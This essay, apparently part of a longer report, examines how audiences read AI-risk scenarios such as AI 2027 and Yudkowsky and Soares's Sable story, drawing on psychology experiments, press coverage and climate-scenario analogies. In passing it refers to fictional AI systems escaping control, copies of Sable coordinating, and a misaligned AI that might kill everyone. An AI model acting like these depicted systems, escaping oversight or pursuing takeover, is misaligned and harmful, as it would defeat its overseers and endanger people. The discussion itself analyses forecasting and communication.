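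Yudkowsky and Soares also admit to making the story easier to believe. They set it in the near future because that is easier to write. They slowed down Sable's rise because, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, a sudden leap would have felt less plausible, even though real history contains such leaps. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that would confuse readers, and call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Leaving out strange events that are likely to occur in some form can make a story more convincing without making it more probable, just as adding plausible causes can. Sable's story is believable partly because of these choices, so its believability is little evidence of how likely extinction is.

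The website isn't completely consistent about the label. In a list of answers about the second part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote the ending as they did because it is their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". A guess about what physics allows is different from a guess about what will happen, so both labels can be right. Readers who have just learned that the story isn't a prediction may miss the distinction.

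The book puts some of its caveats into the plot. Mowshowitz notes that Sable often tries several tactics at once, and that which one works doesn't matter to the story. The book also makes things harder for Sable by having many plans fail that might well have succeeded. This reminds readers of the other routes just when they might start to rely on one.

But having several possible tactics at one step doesn't help with steps that have no alternative. Mowshowitz identifies three steps that readers could dispute: the copies of Sable all work together, Sable gets well ahead of every other AI, and nobody works out what is happening in time to organise a response. If a critic shows that one of these is very unlikely, "not a prediction" is a good answer only if catastrophe could also happen without it. Mowshowitz thinks it could. He expects rivalry between several superintelligent AIs to end badly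 too, and doubts that people's suspicions would change the result much.

He agrees with most of the book but would add "probably" to the title. That word would qualify the book's general claim, while "not a prediction" qualifies only the story. It would also bear more directly on the dispute with the book's critics. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects to Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty that everyone would die, calling this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Disclaiming the details of Sable's escape doesn't address that objection.

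### Experiments on fiction labels and warnings

Psychologists have found that labeling a story "fiction" does surprisingly little to stop readers from believing it, even though that label should discourage belief more than any other.

In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published four experiments on how absorbed readers are in a story, which they called transportation. According to *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*, they built a questionnaire to measure transportation and found that highly absorbed readers were more likely to adopt the story's values. In the best-known story they used, a psychiatric patient kills a young girl at a shopping centre. Green and Brock told some readers that the story was true and others that it was fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or how far their beliefs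 moved towards the story.

They measured opinions of the characters and beliefs about the world, such as how common violence is and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. They did not ask whether these exact events had happened. The equivalent for the Toronto story would be to ask readers how dangerous AI is, not whether engineers in Toronto will lose control of a system in 2031. A reader who knows the story is invented could still come away more worried about AI in general.

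Readers who become more worried after reading a story aren't necessarily making a mistake if they learned from it about a danger they hadn't considered. But some become more worried only because the story absorbed them, which isn't a good reason, and the label doesn't seem to prevent this.

In 2006, Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested whether people believe false details they read in fiction. Participants read short stories that contained false statements about the real world, and later took a general knowledge test. They often gave the false answers they had read. Warning them beforehand that fiction can contain errors did not reduce this, and neither did giving them easier stories, which should have left them more attention for checking. Asking them to press a key every time they noticed an error reduced the number of false answers but didn't eliminate them.

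AI scenarios mix fact and invention in much the same way. *AI 2027* gives an estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-4, a real system, and soon afterwards states that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, which was a forecast at the time of writing. Months later, a reader may remember both as facts. A general warning in the foreword probably wouldn't prevent this if Marsh and Fazio's result applies, but marking each forecast as a forecast might.

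Fiction doesn't always persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018) cites both of these studies among many that found stories could change people's beliefs, but its own experiments found no such effect. People who watched an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government cover-ups and aliens, did not become more inclined to believe in conspiracy theories. Viewers presumably knew the series was fiction, but the researchers didn't compare labels, so the label may not be the reason. A scenario with charts, footnotes and a forecasting team behind it also looks much less like fiction than a television drama.

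These experiments concern whether a story is true. Readers of AI scenarios face the harder task of understanding that a story can be the writer's sincere best guess and still have a tiny chance of coming true. None of the three studies tested whether a label can convey this, or asked people to estimate the probabilities of the exact story and the general claim.

### Titles, placement and repetition

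Many people see a scenario's title but never its caveats. Lifland told AXRP that the name *AI 2027* helped draw more attention to the date than the team had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median. In MIRI's review, Max Harms wrote that nobody associated with the scenario, with one possible exception, seemed to expect AI to move as fast as the scenario depicted.

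Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". This summarizes the difference between the mode and the median well, but it was on his blog, and the scenario itself still had 2027 in its name. The AI Futures Project later acknowledged that it hadn't reported these figures very prominently.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book causes a different problem, because it states their general claim without the condition about current methods or any hint of doubt. It names no date, company or method, so it doesn't contradict the label on Sable's story. Someone who sees only the title will roughly know what they believe and will have no reason to confuse that belief with the plot.

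Corrections also don't reach every copy. The preface to the PDF edition of *AI 2027* warns that "much of this is guesswork" but doesn't mention that 2027 was a mode. Someone who downloaded the scenario in its first seven months, or heard about it from a friend, wouldn't see the paragraph added to the website in November.

Marsh and Fazio's results suggest repeating a caveat where it matters, as *AI 2027* does with boxes at points where its authors become less certain. But readers who have to stop at every forecast will find the story harder to follow, and Green and Brock found that less absorbed readers were less persuaded. A writer who wants to make the danger vivid may not welcome that, though it's less of a drawback if the aim is for readers to judge the danger accurately.

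A label could also include numbers. The forecaster in the table above might write, "We chose 2027 because it is the most likely single year, but we think there is a 77% chance that general AI will take longer." For the Toronto story, the writer could give one probability for the exact events and another for an AI catastrophe by any route. Showing both figures would make them harder to confuse, though readers might still remember only the larger one, or only the story.

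## How audiences have read detailed AI scenarios

Two readers can take different things from the same scenario, and its authors may endorse only some of them. The table lists five things a reader might take from *AI 2027*.

| What the reader takes | Example | The authors' position |
|---|---|---|
| A date | AI overtakes humans at everything in 2027 | The most likely single year, with a later median |
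| Exact events | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Each detail is unlikely |
| A mechanism | AI speeds up AI research, and a race leads people to ignore warning signs | One of the large questions they tried hardest to get right |
| A possibility | Something like this could happen soon | True, and a reason to prepare |
| A recommendation | The committee should vote to slow down | Their preference, but not the purpose of the scenario |

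A reader can be wrong about just one of these. For example, someone who thinks the authors promised superhuman AI in 2027 has misread the date but may still have understood the mechanism.

Most of the evidence about how people read the scenario comes from press articles, disputes between specialists and the authors' recollections. This evidence shows that some people misread the scenario, but not how many.

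### The newspapers and the date

*AI 2027* attracted far more attention than its authors expected. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, told AXRP that the reaction was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations, and Axios reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read it. On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates, and several publications reported this as a retreat. The group replied on 27 January 2026 with a post that named five of the publications and sorted their mistakes into three kinds.

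| Publication | Implied the authors had been confident of 2027 | Compared an old mode with a new median | Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daily Mirror | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inc | Yes | | |
| The Independent | | Yes | Yes |
| Washington Post | | Yes | Yes |

The last column is about the group's website. At first, the site showed the model's results with Lifland's settings because he was its first author. A note beside the graph explained this, but journalists attributed the dates to Daniel Kokotajlo, who is better known.

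Inc's article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) begins by stating that Kokotajlo had forecast the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario itself, almost everyone dies in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. April was the month the scenario was published, in 2025. A clearer label on the scenario probably wouldn't have helped, because the article gets the plot wrong as well as the authors' confidence in it.

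The Guardian was more careful. Its article, which also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, correctly calls *AI 2027* a scenario, but reports that Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The headline applies "possible" to the destruction but not to its date. The forecast that had moved was for AI that can write code by itself and so speed up its own development. That is a different event from doom, and adding a few years to the forecast doesn't give a date for the end of humanity. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks a misaligned AI would probably not kill everyone, and that many of the authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the story.

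Inc gave Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence as 2034, so its readers would have seen a delay of seven years. The AI Futures Project's records show that his median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task changed by between two and three years. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so the two comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is still large.

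His earlier forecasts had moved much further in the other direction. The group estimates that his median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and it had reached 2027 by the end of 2022. Someone who knew this would have seen the January change as a small reversal.

The group chose which articles to complain about and would not have listed accurate ones, so the correction isn't a survey. But it does show that national newspapers mistook the date for a confident prediction even after the authors had added an explanation to the foreword.

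### How far the authors invited it

Lifland accepts that the title helped draw attention to 2027. Some critics go further and argue that authors are responsible for misreadings they could have predicted, so a caveat in the foreword doesn't excuse putting a year in the title. The usual reply is that readers will ignore caveats no matter how many forecasters add.

A range of years in the title would have been more accurate, but it would also have misled people. Lifland told AXRP that he saw about a 20% chance that AI able to fully automate coding would arrive by the end of 2027, and about a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2040. By those figures, which are now out of date, even a scenario called "AI 2027–2040" would have left out the roughly 25% chance that such AI arrives later or not at all.

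The authors could also have left the year out. In an online discussion of the title, Kokotajlo recalled that the team had held a survey to choose it, and said that in hindsight only one of his three favourites, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Another participant objected that most of the scenario is about how AI gets to that point and very little describes superintelligence. That title might therefore have misled readers about the subject instead of the date.

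Critics also objected to the story's presentation. It has a side panel of numerical forecasts and a set of research supplements, some with computer simulations. The critics argued that people are more likely to treat a story as a serious forecast when it comes with what looks like rigorous modelling. This seems right, and the authors did want people to treat it as a forecast. It is less clear whether readers understood what the modelling supported.

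Lifland's account suggests that many would not have. The team did most of the work on computing power early and used the results in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but Lifland says they mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. A reader who assumed that the simulations had produced the date would have had the order of events mostly backwards. A caveat about uncertainty would not correct this misunderstanding about where the date came from.

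The blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. Lifland says the group changed the model in response to some of the points, but he thinks titotal was too dismissive of the value of this kind of work. The model's flaws would have removed most of the reason to believe the forecast date if the date had come from the model. But it came mainly from the authors' judgement, so the flaws show that this judgement had less support than the supplements suggested.

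In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Even a careful reader could not have been sure, because the supplements implied the first while some of the authors were assuming the second. The group has now settled on the second.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by 2028 if nobody slows it down, and there is a 40% chance that governments or companies slow it down enough to prevent this. The overall chance is then 30%. A newspaper that reported the forecast as "50% by 2028" would quote the forecaster's number accurately but mislead readers by leaving out the condition.

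The authors therefore share the blame for some of these errors. A journalist who wanted to compare like with like would have had to search for the old medians and new modes. The authors have since changed the website to display Kokotajlo's settings by default. But they probably could have done little about an article that wrongly gave April 2027 as the date for the end of the world.

### When the date moved back

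The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group estimated that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Among the misses it listed, China does not seem to have merged its AI projects as it did in the story, and the largest numerical error was a forecast of how much the public would care about AI.

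In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

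All the authors now think that AI capable of replacing a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

Anyone who remembers the January headlines but missed the later updates will think the authors have given up on 2027. Even if superhuman AI does arrive that year, the newspapers will have been wrong about what the authors believed in 2025. Someone who gives a horse a one-in-five chance, the highest in the race, has not confidently predicted that it will win, even if it does.

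People who know the subject well are already shortening the new forecasts in much the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports the 35–65% range correctly and then sums it up as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". This summary turns roughly even odds into a prediction. It also changes the milestone, since the group uses "superintelligence" for AI that is much better than the best humans, not just better.

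The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does something similar in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), his introduction to a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. He writes that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. A few paragraphs later, he writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". This may be fair, since Kokotajlo has expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group. But a listener who remembers only the second statement won't know how sure Kokotajlo is.

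### Readers who looked past the date

METR's report is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but Tadepalli's main argument is that it doesn't show that the resulting AI would soon outperform experts in other fields. That step might require data that companies can only collect slowly, outside the laboratory. If he is right, moving the scenario's date from 2027 to 2029 would not fix the problem. His objection is useful because he identifies the step he doubts and explains what evidence would bear on it.

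Kokotajlo and Erdil largely agree that such AI is possible but disagree about when it might arrive. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing it before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. According to Patel, they agree that a workable plan is needed either way. One sceptical blogger made a similar point by suggesting that critics who focused on the timeline add 20 years to it and see whether they feel much better.

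Lifland thinks many readers correctly concluded that powerful AI could arrive quickly, and that people who became interested in AI safety through *AI 2027* probably understand the danger better than if they had come to it another way. He is judging his own work, though, and people who go on to join the field are likely to have read more closely than most. He was disappointed that few people built on the scenario and that the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the team had hoped. The invitation to write other branches therefore seems to have widened the discussion less than the team intended.

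Kokotajlo also uses the scenario's details to update his forecast. He checks whether events are following roughly the same path and estimates how fast they are moving along it. At 75% of the scenario's speed, for example, AI would be able to automate coding by mid-2027. This method needs specific milestones, but the exact story doesn't have to be probable. It works less well if events follow a different path, because there is then no single speed to measure.

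### What a fall in share prices can show

Investors provide a different kind of evidence, because they act on what they read. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story about an economic crisis caused by AI, which it labelled "a scenario, not a prediction". Share prices fell on 23 February, and some people took this to mean that investors had ignored the label. News reports that day also gave other causes, so it's unclear how much the story contributed to the fall.

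Even if the story had caused the whole fall, that would not prove that anyone had misread it. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 in normal times and $40 in a crisis like the one in the story. An investor who gives the crisis a 2% chance should value them at $98.80. If the story describes a danger the investor had not considered, and the investor raises that chance to 5%, the value drops to $97. The investor would then sell at any price above $97, while still believing there is a 95% chance that the crisis won't happen.

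The size of the fall is more informative. For the same shares to lose 10%, the investor's estimate would have to rise from 2% to about 18%. That is a large increase to base on an invented story, particularly if its arguments were already public. A fall of that size would suggest that some investors had given the story too much weight or had learned something else that day.

But investors also sell because they expect others to sell. A trader who has read the story carefully and thinks it is nonsense may still sell before less careful readers do. Prices therefore reflect both what investors believe about AI and what they believe about one another, so a researcher who wanted to know how investors had read the label would have to ask them.

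### How one climate scenario became the default

In climate research, readers have chosen one scenario from a set and treated it as the forecast. Researchers developed four pathways for the concentration of greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre. Many studies and news reports came to describe it as "business as usual".

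In a 2020 article in Nature, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to present RCP8.5, the worst-case emissions scenario, as the most likely outcome, and they wanted researchers to stop doing so. RCP8.5 assumes that coal use will increase about fivefold by the end of the century, which they considered increasingly implausible.

The set had four pathways, so readers had no middle one to pick. They settled on the top one, probably because it was the only one that assumed no policies to limit climate change. Researchers need a future without such policies to show what the policies would achieve. Readers can easily go from "no climate policy" to "business as usual" to "where the world is heading" without noticing the assumptions about coal.

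Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in a reply later that year. They said that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of those in the scenario, and that it was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that it was a poor guide even to near-term emissions. A scenario can match the past for 15 years and still be a poor forecast for 2100, just as *AI 2027* could be right about 2026 and wrong about everything after the vote.

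Readers could misread the AI Futures Project's forecasts in the same way. Since August 2026, the forecasts have described what will happen if nobody slows AI down, which makes them a baseline without new policy, like RCP8.5. People who want to show the benefits of a slowdown will find them a convenient comparison. After enough repetition, readers may take them as unconditional forecasts, although the group now recommends a policy intended to prevent what they describe.

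### An experiment on personal stories

Two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested more directly how stories about policy risks affect people. The risks were cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, rather than AI. Each experiment randomly divided participants into three groups, with 1,007 Americans in the first experiment and 894 people in the second. One group spent six or seven minutes writing a story about how the event would affect their own lives, with an AI system suggesting how to continue. Another read a story by an expert on the same subject. The third used the AI system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

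The table shows how much more the first group was affected than each of the others, in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how relevant and easy to imagine the risk felt. "Support" covers attitudes such as how much people thought the government should spend.

| Personal story compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: support | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
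| An expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| An unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would put the average person who wrote about satellites ahead of about 70% of those who read the expert's story.

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed attitudes much more about satellites than about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had settled opinions about science funding. In that experiment, attitudes hardly changed except among people who knew little about the subject. AI risk may have been more like satellites a few years ago and may be becoming more like science funding. If so, vivid scenarios will change fewer minds as people become familiar with the subject.

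For science funding, the comparison with the expert's story is hard to interpret because the stories differed in tone as well as in whether they were about the participant. The expert's story was a hopeful one about a new treatment that cured a girl's cancer, while the personal stories were alarming ones about a 14-month wait for a specialist. None of the groups read a plain argument, so the experiments don't show whether stories work better than arguments.

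The experiments also don't show whether people came to think the events more likely. The questions about closeness covered how clearly people could imagine the effects and how relevant the issue felt to their lives. Someone could give the highest answer to both and still think an attack on satellites very unlikely. Since each participant worked with only one story, the experiments can't show whether reading several would have made a difference.

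The comments people wrote afterwards bear more directly on the conjunction problem. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaint. It helped some people picture the consequences of the cuts and gave others a reason to reject the story. Some doubters accepted that a patient might wait that long but didn't believe science funding would be the cause, so they were objecting to a causal step in the story. In the second experiment, the most common complaint was that the events were implausible, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

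Complaints like this were more common in the satellite experiment, even though attitudes changed more there. The people who complained may not have been the ones who changed their minds, but the stories increased support for satellite security on average even though some readers didn't believe the details.

Personal detail could also obscure causes and policy. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the science funding experiment came from people who had focused on their own medical problem and thought less about funding as a policy. Some participants in the satellite experiment felt that their story had described the disruption without explaining how an attack would cause it or how better security would prevent it. A reader of the Toronto story could likewise remember the blackout in Portugal and forget the skipped safety tests.
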